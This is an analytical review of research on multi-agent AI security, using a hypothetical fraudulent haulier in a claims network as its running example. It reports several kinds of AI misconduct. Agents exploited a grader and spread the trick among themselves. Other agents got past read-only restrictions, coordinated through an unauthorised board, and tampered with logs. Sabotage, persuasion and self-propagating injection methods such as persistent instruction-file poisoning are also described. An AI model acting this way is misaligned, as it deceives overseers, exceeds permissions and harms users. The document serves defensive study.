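The 2026 paper by Brown and colleagues describes a monitor for attacks spread over several accounts. It groups similar requests from different users and passes suspicious groups to a language model. When harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones by ten to one, it caught 81 to 87% of attacks and blocked 2.4 to 3.1% of harmless conversations. A monitor that read one conversation at a time caught 75% at a similar false-alarm rate. At a hundred to one, the grouping monitor caught 66% and the other 55%, with 1.5% of harmless conversations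 blocked. A large service would have a much higher ratio, and at the same false-alarm rate it would wrongly block 15,000 of every million harmless conversations. Brown and colleagues say that the monitor does not solve the problem.

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports better figures for a system that ignores accounts and looks for requests that seem to serve the same hidden purpose. It caught more than 76% of harmful goals, with a false-alarm rate below 0.2%. Four months later, the same first author and other colleagues tested TwinGate and nine other policies on the programming tasks. The harmless traffic now included 11,393 requests for the exact functions an attacker needed. Each policy was allowed to block at most 1% of these and 0.5% of unrelated requests. TwinGate blocked essentially nothing, perhaps partly because it had learned from other kinds of harmful task. The best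 policy within both limits still let 97.6% of attacks succeed.

Sun and colleagues also prove that reading the requests more carefully cannot fix this. Suppose three accounts each ask for one part of a harmful program. The accounts may belong to three strangers with honest projects, or to one person who will combine the answers. The service's records are identical in both cases, so any rule based on those records must treat them alike.

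They then calculate the best that an ideal monitor could do if it knew exactly what each request was for. If the attacker gets one try at each part and new accounts are indistinguishable, the lowest possible attack success rate is

max(0, 1 − B/D)

Here B is the maximum number of harmless look-alike requests the service will block. D is the number of look-alikes for the part of each task that has the fewest, summed over all tasks. In the paper's data D was 1,998, so stopping every attack would mean blocking 17.5% of the look-alikes. With the limit at 1%, or about 114 requests, the formula still gives an attack success rate of 94%.

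The ideal monitor does better when it knows who is asking. When the harmless look-alike requests came from recognisable repeat customers and the attack came from new accounts, it could stop every attack that tried each part once while blocking only 0.8% of those harmless requests. But 37% of attacks still succeeded when the attacker could try each part twice. A service therefore also needs some way to link accounts or make new ones expensive.

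That is hard for current services. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) covers a related problem, in which people use many accounts to copy a commercial model's abilities. One provider reported about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A test based on the content of the questions identified only 12 to 31% of the accounts working together, although nearly all the accounts it flagged were correct matches.

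### The same division inside a network

Suppose a haulier plans to claim for water damage that never happened. His agent asks the supplier's agent for the packing list and batch numbers, the retailer's agent when the goods arrived, and the insurer's agent what evidence a water-damage claim requires. These are ordinary questions in a claims network, and the other agents are right to answer them. The haulier's model then writes the false report, which an aligned model might have refused to do. A safety test of the other three agents would find nothing wrong.

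The experiments mostly measured the skill a weak model gains from a strong one, but Jones and colleagues note that models can also differ in the tools and information available to them. These differences may matter more in a network. A stronger open-weight model could write a more convincing report without help, but it would still need the supplier's batch numbers and the insurer's approval. Better open-weight models therefore do not make the other agents less useful to a dishonest operator.

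The claims network has an advantage over a public AI service because it has only four known members, so the haulier cannot easily come back as a hundred new customers. All the answers also go openly to his agent, so the other firms could work out who had collected what by comparing their logs. But those logs contain business details that the firms may not want to share. If they don't compare them, the insurer is the most likely to notice the fraud, because it receives the finished claim for payment.

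## One stubborn or malicious agent in a group that must agree

A dishonest haulier may need the other agents only to agree with his agent, not to do any work for him. His agent may get them to agree just by repeatedly blaming the supplier's packing, even though it has no evidence that they don't already have.

Abedini and colleagues calculated how far one stubborn or malicious agent can shift a group's conclusion. They used Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen's 1990 model of how people influence each other's opinions, then compared it with the behaviour of groups of language models.

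### The Friedkin–Johnsen model

In this model, an agent's new opinion is a weighted average of its starting opinion, its current opinion and the opinions of the agents it hears from. For agent i, the rule is

bᵢ(t+1) = γᵢsᵢ + (1 − γᵢ)αᵢbᵢ(t) + (1 − γᵢ)(1 − αᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼbⱼ(t)

- bᵢ(t) is the agent's opinion in round t, written as a probability for each possible answer, such as 70% for bad packing and 30% for rough driving.
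- sᵢ is its opinion before the discussion starts.
- γᵢ is its stubbornness, the weight between 0 and 1 that it always gives to its starting opinion.
- αᵢ is its resistance to peers, also between 0 and 1. It sets how much of the remaining weight goes to the agent's current opinion, and the rest goes to its peers.
- wᵢⱼ is the share of agent i's attention to its peers that goes to agent j. These shares add up to 1, and Σⱼ means that the rule sums over all of those peers.

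For example, with γ = 1/3 and α = 1/2, the agent gives equal weight to its initial opinion, its current opinion and the opinions it receives from others.

Fully agreeable agents have γ = 0, so nothing ties them to their starting opinions. Without an attacker, they converge on a compromise, which is the simple average of their starting opinions if they all influence each other equally. If a single agent never changes its opinion, all the others eventually adopt it.

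Suppose five agreeable agents are certain that the driver was at fault, and a sixth, the attacker, is certain that it was the packing. Each agent hears all the others and weights them equally. The five have α = 1/2, so each gives half the weight to its peers and a fifth of that half to the attacker. In the first round, each therefore moves a tenth of the way towards the attacker's view. The attacker's opinion never changes, so in each later round they move a tenth of the remaining distance. After seven rounds all five think bad packing is the more likely cause, and with enough rounds they become certain of it, even though they outnumber the attacker.

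The attacker can succeed without being competent or well regarded. If the other agents listen to it less, they still give in but take longer.

### How position changes the attacker's share

Real agents usually keep some attachment to their starting opinions, because their instructions and training do not change during the discussion. The group then settles on a mixture of opinions. What matters is each honest agent's susceptibility ψ, the weight its peers' opinions carry in its final opinion:

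ψ = (1 − γ)(1 − α) / (1 − (1 − γ)α)

An agent that splits its weight equally among its starting opinion, its current opinion and its peers' opinions has a ψ of 0.5. Once its opinion stops changing, the third it gives to its current opinion no longer matters, so its starting opinion and its peers count equally.

The attacker's share of the outcome is the weight of its opinion in the average of everyone's final opinions, including its own. Abedini and colleagues derive this share for three positions. The attacker may be the hub (the central agent) of a star network, a leaf that hears only the hub, or a member of a fully connected network. With N agents, and with honest agents that hear the attacker giving it a share wₐ of their attention, the results are

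hub: 1/N + (N − 1)ψ/N

fully connected: 1/N + wₐ(N − 1)ψ / [N(1 − ψ(1 − wₐ))]

leaf: 1/N + wₐψ(1 + (N − 2)ψ) / [N(1 − ψ²(1 − wₐ))]

In this example, six agents have ψ = 0.5 and give each peer equal attention, so wₐ is 0.2 for an agent with five peers. The attacker's view counts as 1 and the honest agents' starting view counts as 0.

If the attacker is the hub, each leaf receives messages only from the attacker and ends halfway, at 0.5. The average over all six agents is (1 + 5 × 0.5)/6, or about 0.58.

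In a fully connected group, each honest agent ends at the same value x. Its peers are the attacker, at 1, and four other honest agents, at x, so x = 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.8x). This gives x = 1/6, and the attacker's share is about 0.31.

If the attacker is a leaf, it can reach the other leaves only through an honest hub. The hub ends at 0.125 and the honest leaves at half that, so the attacker's share is about 0.23.

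The same formulas give the shares for a group of four, such as the claims network, and for a very large group:

| Attacker's position | Four agents | Six agents | Very large group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Fully connected | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Leaf of a star | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0 |

Adding honest agents reduces the influence of an attacker that is a leaf or a peer, because each new agent takes some of the attention the attacker would otherwise get. It barely helps against an attacker at the hub, since each new leaf also receives messages only from the hub.

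The zero shares assume that agents pay equal attention to their neighbours. If an attacker were persuasive enough to keep a fifth of its neighbours' attention as the group grew, it would keep a share of about 0.17 of the outcome in a fully connected group of any size, and 0.06 as a leaf. In the six-agent example, a fully connected attacker would need two-thirds of everyone's attention to control more than half the outcome. A leaf could not do so even with all of the hub's attention.

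Abedini and colleagues conclude that star networks, which are common in systems with a central coordinating agent, have a smaller safety margin, and this is true in the worst case. But if nobody knows which agent is bad, it is equally likely to be in any of the six positions, and its average share in the star is about 0.29, slightly less than in the fully connected group. So a star is a reasonable design for the claims network if the firms have good reason to trust whoever runs the hub. They should not let the haulier's agent collect everyone's statements and circulate the summary.

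### Tests with language models

The researchers ran groups of four, six and eight agents, with every agent in a group on the same model. They tested six models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and the smaller Ministral 3 14B. The tasks were 100 everyday reasoning questions and 100 questions about which software tool suits a request, each with five possible answers. The attacker's prompt gave it a random wrong answer and told it to defend that answer as its own view. The agents argued in ordinary language for ten rounds and reported a probability for each answer after every round. The researchers fitted the Friedkin–Johnsen rule to these probabilities afterwards; the agents did not use it themselves.

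The rule fitted well, accounting for 85 to 98% of the variation in the reported opinions, depending on the model and task. When the researchers fitted it only to the earlier rounds, it still accounted for 77 to 97% of the variation in the last three. This prediction is less impressive than it looks, because opinions usually settled in fewer than ten rounds, and settled opinions are easy to predict.

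Attack success was the share of honest agents that began with the right answer and ended with a wrong one, on questions that all of them got right without an attacker. In groups of six, it averaged 65% with the attacker at the hub, 33% in a fully connected group and 24% with the attacker at a leaf. The theory predicts this order. These figures are also close to the shares of 0.58, 0.31 and 0.23, but that is probably a coincidence, because the worked example simply assumed a susceptibility of 0.5, and an agent's change of answer is different from a shift in the average opinion.

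In one discussion, an attacker at a leaf persuaded all five honest agents to choose the wrong tool. A user wanted to send a text message, and the honest agents at first correctly chose a tool named SMS_v2. The attacker argued for one named petFood, claiming that the obvious name was a trap and that petFood was the real messaging tool's internal label. The hub accepted this in the first round of discussion, the others followed in the second, and all six agents agreed on petFood until the end.

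Larger groups generally resisted the attacker better, though size helped least when the attacker was at the hub. Prompts that made the honest agents more persuasive also helped, especially when combined with prompts that made them more stubborn. Ministral 3 14B remained vulnerable under every prompt, perhaps because smaller models have trouble staying in character.

Some of the results do not fit the theory, which predicts that more agreeable agents are always easier to capture. With the attacker at the hub, gpt-oss-120b agents gave up correct answers to the everyday questions 99% of the time when their prompts made them very agreeable, and 31% when the prompts made them moderately agreeable. In a fully connected group the order reversed, with 5% for the very agreeable agents and 13% for the moderately agreeable ones. GPT-5 mini showed the same reversal on the tool questions, with 2% and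 28%. (A caption in the paper calls this trait stubbornness, but the prompts and results fit agreeableness.) A likely reason is that very agreeable agents follow the majority, which was honest in the fully connected group, while a leaf connected only to the attacker has no majority to follow.

### Weighting agents by trust

Making agents more stubborn may prevent the group from ever agreeing, and a stubborn agent that is honest but wrong also pulls the outcome toward its own view. Abedini and colleagues therefore tried to reduce the attention that goes to the attacker.

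In the proposed defence, the system's owner gives every agent ten warm-up questions with known answers and squares each agent's accuracy to get a trust score, so an agent that gets 80% right scores 0.64. During later discussions, the owner attaches each speaker's score to its messages and prompts the listeners to rank the speakers by trust and follow those at the top, even against a majority. Another version starts every agent at 0.5 and updates the scores during the work, using a random fifth of the real questions.

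The researchers also tested an attacker that recognises the warm-up questions, answers them correctly and then starts lying. The table shows attack success for five models, averaged over the three positions and both tasks.

| Model | No defence | Random checks | Warm-up only | Warm-up only, attacker games it | Both, attacker games the warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 49% | 35% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
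| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 5% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 9% | 2% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 16% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

Against an attacker that lies from the start, the warm-up helped every model, and random checks helped all but MiniMax. But when the attacker gamed the warm-up, fixed trust scores were far worse than no defence. Such an attacker can score higher than honest agents that make ordinary mistakes, and the listeners are told to follow the highest-ranked agent. Adding random checks reversed much of the increase in attack success, but for three of the five models it stayed higher than with no defence.

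The defence also needs an owner who knows the right answers and can see each agent's initial answer before it receives the others' messages. Abedini and colleagues acknowledge that this departs from the open network they set out to protect, where nobody has such authority. Voting rules that tolerate a few faulty agents don't need scores, but they also have limits.

The four firms could agree on a neutral administrator and use old claims with known outcomes as test questions. The haulier's agent might assess all of those correctly, because the haulier has no money at stake in them, and mislead the others only about his own shipments. Abedini and colleagues mention, as a problem for future work, a similar attacker that targets particular decisions the test questions do not cover. They report how often attacks succeed, but not how often honest agents would ignore a correct colleague because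 its trust score was low.

### Sabotage that looks like cooperation

An agent that repeats a wrong answer for ten rounds is easy to notice, but *Who's the Mole?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studied saboteurs that appear helpful. Their four tactics were arguing for a workable but inferior solution, steering the group towards a slightly different problem, presenting invented facts as common knowledge, and dragging out the discussion with needless checks.

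Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, and one had covert instructions in its prompt. The groups worked on 100 questions from each of six sets, organized under a coordinator, in layers of command, or as equals. Among equals, accuracy on programming tasks fell from 84% to 51% when the saboteur changed the problem and to 55% when it invented facts. Dragging out the discussion had little effect on most answers but made the models process 68% more text on one set of general-knowledge questions. In the claims network, a party that benefits from delay might be content to prolong the discussion.

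Groups with a coordinator lost less on the programming tasks, where invented facts cut their accuracy from 72% to 61%. This fits the finding that a saboteur away from the centre has less influence. The researchers placed the saboteur in a random role and warn that a compromised coordinator could make the system highly vulnerable.

One result seems to contradict the dilution calculated above. When Xie and colleagues enlarged a group of equals from three agents to six, still with one saboteur that changed the problem, accuracy on the programming tasks dropped from 56% to 31%. More rounds of discussion also lowered accuracy. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, each new honest agent brings its own opinion, which counts against the attacker's. In a programming discussion, a new agent may instead build on what the previous speaker wrote and take the group further from the original problem. The saboteur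 may not be responsible for the whole drop, since the hospital experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues suggests that larger teams can coordinate worse even without one. Inviting more agents may therefore not make the four firms' decisions safer.

To find saboteurs, Xie and colleagues built a detector that scores each agent's personality from its writing, using six traits that include honesty and humility. If an agent's scores drift, the detector asks it increasingly pointed questions, using a method based on police interrogation. They tested the detector on general-knowledge discussions using F1, which combines the share of accusations that are correct with the share of saboteurs caught. It scored between 65 and 81 out of 100 on the four covert tactics, compared with more than 89 for undisguised attacks in groups with a coordinator. Saboteurs that caused delay in groups of equals were the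 hardest to find. The detector missed 44% of them, and 24% of its accusations were wrong.

These rates would probably be worse in the claims network. All the agents in the experiment shared one model, so an agent that wrote differently from the others was somewhat suspicious. The four firms' agents would run different models and write differently anyway. The haulier's agent might also favour him from its first message, in which case its behaviour would not drift.

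The remedies also suit the haulier's case poorly. Xie and colleagues tested them on saboteurs that argued for inferior solutions. Removing the saboteur raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points in several of the knowledge and arithmetic tests but lowered it on programming, apparently because the group lost a worker. Reminding the saboteur of its proper role raised programming accuracy by 2 to 4 points. The other firms cannot simply remove the haulier's agent from a dispute he is party to, and a reminder is unlikely to override the instructions he gave it.

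### Models trained to misbehave

The attackers described so far were ordinary models with hostile prompts. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Among Us*, came closer to the dark-model case by also changing the model itself. They made bad versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, in four ways:

- a hostile prompt;
- steering, which adds a "malicious" direction to the model's activations while it runs;
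- further training on wrong and unsafe answers;
- reinforcement learning with the rewards reversed, so that worse answers earned more.

They then added one bad model to a group of five ordinary versions of Qwen2.5-7B, each trained for a different subject, and ran the groups on ten tests.

The damage depended on how the group divided its work. When a program chose one model to answer each question, average scores fell by up to 22% with one such program and 35% with another. If the program picks the bad model, no other model sees the question. When the models read and revised each other's answers, scores fell by at most about 5% in a debate and 7% when they gave each other feedback. The claims network works more like a debate.

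In the first arrangement, tests with prompted attackers underestimated the danger, since these attackers reduced scores by about 3% on average, compared with 12% for the models trained on reversed rewards. In debates, the two kinds of attacker had similar effects. The average score over the ten tests was 0.58 without a bad model, 0.56 with a prompted one and 0.57 with one trained on reversed rewards. The model trained on wrong answers did the most harm, but the score only fell to 0.54.

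One especially relevant test measures whether models decline requests that they should decline. The ordinary group scored 0.30 after a debate. The score fell to 0.23 when the group included the model trained on wrong and unsafe answers, 0.24 with the one trained on reversed rewards, and 0.20 with the steered one. With a prompted attacker, it was 0.32. So altering a member's weights or activations made the group worse at declining these requests, and an experiment that used only prompts would have missed this effect. However, the ordinary group was already poor at this, and larger models might resist the influence better.

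The effect varied across tests. In a debate among five models from different developers, the score on school mathematics rose from 0.74 to 0.78 or 0.79 when Yang and colleagues added a model trained to give wrong answers. It fell to 0.67 with a prompted attacker and to 0.54 with a steered one. Training a model to give wrong answers when it works alone does not necessarily make it good at persuading others.

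Yang and colleagues also tested a supervisor, a separate model that scores each member's first answer and excludes the lowest scorers from the discussion. This method and a version in which the members vote on which ones to exclude together restored about 95% of the original performance on average, and about 89% on the test of declining requests. In debates the repaired group sometimes did better than the original group, which had no bad model, so part of the recovery came from dropping weak answers. A supervisor can judge a mathematics answer fairly easily, but it would have more trouble with the haulier's account of a damaged load, which may be false and still read well.

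### What removing refusals would change

Even the trained attackers in this study differ from typical dark models. Yang and colleagues trained them to give wrong, misleading or unsafe answers, whereas the haulier's model has only lost its tendency to refuse. That loss does not by itself make a model stubborn or persuasive. In Abedini and colleagues' experiments, the attacker was as capable as its peers and was stubborn because it was prompted to be.

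A limited search found no experiment that places an abliterated model in a group of ordinary models and asks them to agree. The closest is Fafuła's stock-prediction study, in which the last stage of a multi-agent system made the predictions. Fafuła replayed the same recorded inputs each time and changed only the model that made the final decision, so the differences in the predictions came from the altered model. However, that model never had to defend its decision to other agents, and they had no chance to change it.

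It is unclear from his results how such a model would behave in a discussion, since the edit raised stated confidence in Qwen but lowered it in Gemma. If an abliterated model stated its views more confidently, other agents might give it more attention, which would raise wₐ. The model might equally become more willing to go along with its peers. Researchers could test this by running Abedini and colleagues' discussions with an abliterated model in one position and no instruction to be stubborn, then estimating that agent's γ and α.

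The experiments so far suggest that a haulier who wants to rig a decision does not need an uncensored model, since prompting an ordinary one can be enough. An uncensored model would help mainly with claims that an ordinary model would refuse to argue, such as a false accusation of theft against a named warehouse worker. An honest haulier could also cause the problem by telling an ordinary, safety-trained agent never to admit liability, an instruction his insurer might well recommend.

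## Harmful instructions and conduct that spread from agent to agent

The stubborn agent in Abedini and colleagues' experiments had to repeat its claim in every round. Because one agent's output is another agent's input, an attacker can avoid this repetition by using a prompt injection that each recipient copies into its own messages.

If the haulier's agent passes on the line about the claimant's medical file, the supplier's agent receives it from a partner it deals with every day and may trust it more than a stranger's document. The line keeps spreading only if each agent obeys it, has the tools to carry it out, and can reach an agent that has not yet received it.

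Lee and Tiwari gave an early account of this kind of attack in *Prompt Infection* (2024). Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) cites it as showing that hostile prompts can spread by themselves among cooperating agents.

Harmful conduct can also spread without a hidden instruction. An agent that sees another agent cheat and get the credit may start to cheat as well.

### One message in Microsoft's network

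Microsoft Research attacked its own internal platform, on which more than 100 agents each acted for a particular person. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and variants of GPT-5, none of which is a dark model, and a timer activated them every few minutes. They could post on a forum, send private messages, arrange meetings, pay each other and trade. The agents had been interacting for weeks by the time of the test, so the setting was closer to a working network than a ten-round laboratory discussion is.

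In one test, the researchers sent one agent a single message, presented as a game, that asked it to fetch private data from its owner's wallet, send the data back, and forward the same request to another agent of its choice. All six agents in the test group did this. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, stopping because the agents reached their limit on actions. By then it had used over 100 model calls, which the platform billed to the victims' owners.

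Six out of six in one group is too small a sample to estimate how often such a message would succeed. But the researchers did not have to plan the message's route, because each agent picked the next victim.

In another test, the attacker used an uninvolved agent as a go-between. The attacker told this agent that it was the target agent's "onboarding buddy" and should ask about the target's set-up and report back. The go-between wrote its own friendly questionnaire instead of forwarding the attacker's message. Over five messages, the target revealed its owner's medical schedule, disability accommodation, pharmacy and emergency contact, and the go-between sent all of this to the attacker.

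The target never received any of the attacker's own text, so a filter for known hostile text would have had nothing to match. In the claims network, the haulier's agent could ask the retailer's agent to check a claimant's details with the insurer. The insurer's log would then show an ordinary question from the retailer.

The attacker also stayed hidden in a test of false rumours. It got one agent to post that another was behaving suspiciously, and encouraged a few others to comment on the post and upvote it. The thread grew to 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 from the original poster. Some agents invented supporting details. One agent called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" and received more downvotes than upvotes.

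Some of the extra honest agents on the forum brought new false evidence, whereas in the Friedkin–Johnsen model they would have diluted the attacker's influence. This may be because nobody on the forum started with an independent opinion about the accused agent, while each firm in the claims network has at least its own records of a shipment.

For the remaining attack, the researchers registered three accounts with official-sounding names. Each account told its victims about the same fictitious audit and named the other two as people who could confirm it. Many agents complied. One listed five of its private contacts and summarised its conversations with them. Another added the attacker's text to its own system prompt, so the instructions could persist after the conversation ended. Some agents refused, one of them on the grounds that several accounts supporting the same claim did not prove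 their authority.

A few agents also began to warn others, although nobody had told them to. One wrote a post about privacy that became one of the most popular on the forum. Other agents later used the post's wording to refuse attacks that had worked before, and some new agents adopted its advice before any attack reached them.

This suggests that a warning can spread through a network by the same paths as a harmful instruction. The evidence is weak, because Microsoft Research does not report how many attacks the post prevented or compare the platform with one without it. The false rumour also spread as a warning, so agents that believe every warning would not be safer.

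The results give reason to distrust tests that examine one agent at a time. Microsoft says that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to prompt injections in an earlier simulated marketplace, where smaller models were vulnerable, but that even GPT-5 struggled in the network. Because the model and the setting both changed, the comparison cannot show how much of the difference came from the network.

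### How far the model matters

In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) varied the model but kept the software around it the same, as the haulier did with his agent. The software was OpenClaw, an open-source program for running an agent on one's own machine, with more than 40,000 active installations. It reads the agent's standing instructions from text files at the start of each session. The agent can edit those files, and by default OpenClaw does not check who asked for a change.

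The attack persuades an agent to add the attacker's instructions to these files, and the agent then treats those instructions as its own rules. Earlier researchers had built Morris II, a self-copying prompt for simplified email assistants, but it lasted only while the poisoned email remained in what the assistant was reading.

Zhang and colleagues counted a trial as a success only if the agent saved the instructions, carried out a hostile task after a restart, and passed the attack on during an ordinary conversation. The attack reached the agent through a link to a web page, an add-on from OpenClaw's public marketplace, or a direct message. They ran 2,250 trials across five models, three routes and three hostile tasks, and 63% succeeded.

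| Model | Web page | Add-on | Direct message | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |

These were ordinary releases with their safety training in place. A firm that replaced Kimi with MiniMax would have roughly tripled its agent's vulnerability to direct messages without removing any safeguards. The ranking also depends on the route of attack. GLM-5 resisted most direct messages but accepted nine in ten of the poisoned add-ons, about as many as MiniMax did.

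With MiniMax and DeepSeek, most attacks that failed did so because of formatting errors in the agent's output, not because the model resisted. Kimi was more selective, saving the attacker's instructions in 65% of trials, passing the attack on in 55% and carrying out the hostile task in 48%. Some Kimi agents therefore spread the attack without carrying out the task themselves, and a partner who watched only for harmful actions would not have noticed them.

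Repeated attempts raised the attack's success rate against some models. It succeeded against DeepSeek 54% of the time on the first attempt and 78% within three attempts, while the rate for GLM-5 rose only from 48% to 56%. Agents that work together exchange messages all day, so a test with one attempt may make a model look safer than it is. Once an agent had saved the instructions, it never removed them on its own, and they remained after five restarts in all 90 trials that tested this.

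The attack also spread less far when agents had to rewrite it. In chains of up to five steps, it travelled an average of 4.8 steps by add-on and 4.1 by web page, but only 3.0 by direct message. A link or a file reaches each new agent unchanged. When agents passed the instructions on in their own words, the details became vaguer, and an order from a coordinator could become a suggestion from a colleague. Each step by direct message succeeded 74% of the time, which gives about a 22% chance of completing all five steps, compared with about 82% for the add-on, where each step succeeded 96% of the time.

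An adapted version of the attack infected agents at similar rates in Hermes Agent, a separate program with additional security features. The cause is therefore unlikely to be a mistake specific to OpenClaw. However, the researchers ran both programs on private networks and wrote the first infected agent's instructions themselves, so they did not measure how often an outsider would succeed in starting such a chain.

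### Agents that obey strangers

The agents in Shapira and colleagues' two-week study also ran on OpenClaw, four of them with Kimi K2.5 and two with Claude Opus 4.6. They had unrestricted use of their machines and could rewrite their own operating instructions. The researchers knew that their setup went against OpenClaw's warning to owners not to let people they distrust contact an agent directly.

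In one of the eleven case studies, a researcher asked Ash, an agent that belonged to a different researcher, to keep a fictional password secret. Ash agreed but then revealed that a secret existed, and the first researcher asked it to delete the email that contained the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. After the researcher pressed it further and approved a drastic solution, it reset its email set-up and lost access to its mail.

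Neither keeping a secret nor deleting an email is harmful in itself, so a model trained to refuse harmful requests had no obvious reason to refuse. Ash's mistakes were to act on a stranger's wishes against its owner's interests and to choose a remedy out of proportion to the problem.

Shapira and colleagues report that, besides passing on unsafe practices, agents shared libellous claims with each other, much as agents did on Microsoft's platform. The team also recorded some failed attacks. It looked for failures that can happen and did not try to measure how often they do. People started most of the agents' actions, and the agents seldom scheduled work for themselves even when they could. An unsafe practice would probably spread faster in a network where a timer starts every agent.

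### Cheating that spread by example

Google DeepMind gave 100 agents 71 mathematics problems to see how a large group collaborates, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. It had not planned to study cheating. Every agent ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and had a system prompt that forbade cheating and warned that the organisers would detect it and give no credit.

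Clark describes the incident in *Import AI 472*, a newsletter on AI research. The agents could post on a public board, message each other privately and read a shared library of every accepted proof. In the first 57 minutes they solved 37 problems honestly. One agent then found that it could redefine the notation in a problem to make the proof trivial, and the automatic grader accepted the result. That proof went into the library, where the other agents could read it. Within 27 minutes, the agents had "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

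DeepMind classed 9% of the agents as exploiters, which used the trick despite the rule, and 5% as converts, which hesitated before joining in. Another 24% refused and reported or opposed the cheating, and 62% never noticed it.

Of the 38 agents that learned of the trick, 14 cheated, or about 37%. Press reports emphasised the lower figure of 14%, which counts all the agents, but most of them never had to decide whether to cheat because the problems ran out before they learned of the trick. The experiment was run only once, so neither percentage can be used to predict what another group would do.

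The agents that started cheating had seen trivial proofs pass the grader and enter the library, and some concluded that the threatened penalty was a bluff. They needed no hostile message from another agent to persuade them. The rules also rewarded cheating, because a problem left the pool once any agent submitted an accepted proof. An honest agent could therefore lose its work to a competitor that had made far less effort. Several agents started cheating after this had happened to them repeatedly.

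All the agents had the same model and the same rule, so checking which model each one ran could not have distinguished the agents that cheated from those that objected. Their behavior most likely differed because they had different experiences during the run and because a model's output is partly random.

The objectors tried several ways to stop the cheating. One reported the fault to the organisers and stopped work until they restored fair conditions. Another posted on the public board that the conference was "a sham". A few proposed technical fixes, as did some of the agents that had cheated. But nobody read the reports while the experiment ran, and the agents had no way to dispute a proof or remove it from the library.

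The claims network could have the same weakness. If the insurer paid backdated reports promptly and queried honest ones, the other agents could learn from the payments alone that backdating works. The retailer's agent might object, but that would only help if somebody at one of the firms read the objection and could stop the payment. A dark model might be the first to try backdating because it is less likely to refuse, although an ordinary model was enough in DeepMind's experiment.

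### OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face attack

Agents have also shared ways around their restrictions when they were not in an experiment on collaboration. Clark reports that researchers found 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents' task allowed them to read the internet but not to write to it. In mid-June 2026 they found a way to post on the wiki through their read access, and they used it to ask for answers, pool results and share techniques for getting past their restrictions.

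The attack on Hugging Face in July was more serious. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents on a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. The agents worked in separate sandboxes but communicated through a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. Agents used the board to coordinate the attack, which lasted several days.

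Greenblatt (2026) says in his summary of the investigation that the agents found a cheat for the whole test within four hours. They then worked together for days on ways to make the scorer accept it, and some tried to tamper with logs. At least one agent refused to take part. A comment on the forum LessWrong about *Brief independent investigation* quotes that agent's reasoning. The agent inferred that another agent was responsible for the malicious files on Hugging Face and called the plan "malicious".

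The same commenter objected to OpenAI's terms for the investigation. The investigators spent a total of six days at the company and let it redact their report. They say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

OpenAI owned all the agents in this network and could look up each one's model and settings, which is far more than the four firms can do. None of the agents ran a dark model. A large group of agents can therefore behave harmfully without a dark model, or even a second operator.

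Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* draws four lessons from this case and others, including a case in which Anthropic's agents together pressed an open-source developer to accept malware. Two of the lessons are that the safety of individual agents often does not carry over to a group, and that copies of a model may go wrong together when they face the same circumstances. A network of different models may be partly protected against this, because a message that works on one may fail on another. The claims network has this variety because each firm can choose its own model, but that freedom also lets the haulier run a dark one.

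### Refusing harm and resisting injection

Refusing a harmful request and resisting an injected instruction are different abilities, so an uncensored model doesn't necessarily pass on hostile instructions more readily. A model refuses a request because its content is harmful, regardless of who made it. To resist an injection, the model has to notice that the instruction came from somebody without the authority to give it, even if the instruction is harmless.

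The haulier's agent should move an inspection to Thursday if the haulier tells it to, but it should not treat the same sentence in the supplier's packing list as an order. *Prompt Injection as an Emerging Threat* (2025) points out that most research on safety training measures whether a model's output is harmful, not whether the model keeps to its task when it receives hostile instructions.

Either ability can stop an injected instruction that asks for something harmful. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) tested recent models with injections that pursued either a fixed goal or one close to the agent's real task. Some of these nearby goals were only incorrect, and others were harmful. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded within three attempts on AgentDyn, one of the study's two sets of agent tasks.

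| Model | Fixed goal | Nearby, incorrect | Nearby, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0% | 16.5% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.0% | 16.8% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.1% | 32.0% | 14.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 35.3% | 11.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.0% | 41.0% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.0% | 43.4% | 10.4% |

All six models almost always resisted the fixed goals, but they failed to resist nearby goals much more often. An instruction to record a slightly wrong delivery time may therefore be a greater risk to the claims network than one to email a medical file to a stranger.

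Every model was also less likely to follow an injection with a harmful goal than one with an incorrect goal. Refusal training may explain part of that difference, and abliteration could remove that part. Abliteration.ai already sells a version of GLM-5.3 without its refusals. If refusal accounted for the whole difference and abliteration changed nothing else, that version would follow harmful nearby injections about 41% of the time instead of 17%. The real change could be much smaller, because the harmful goals may also have been harder to achieve.

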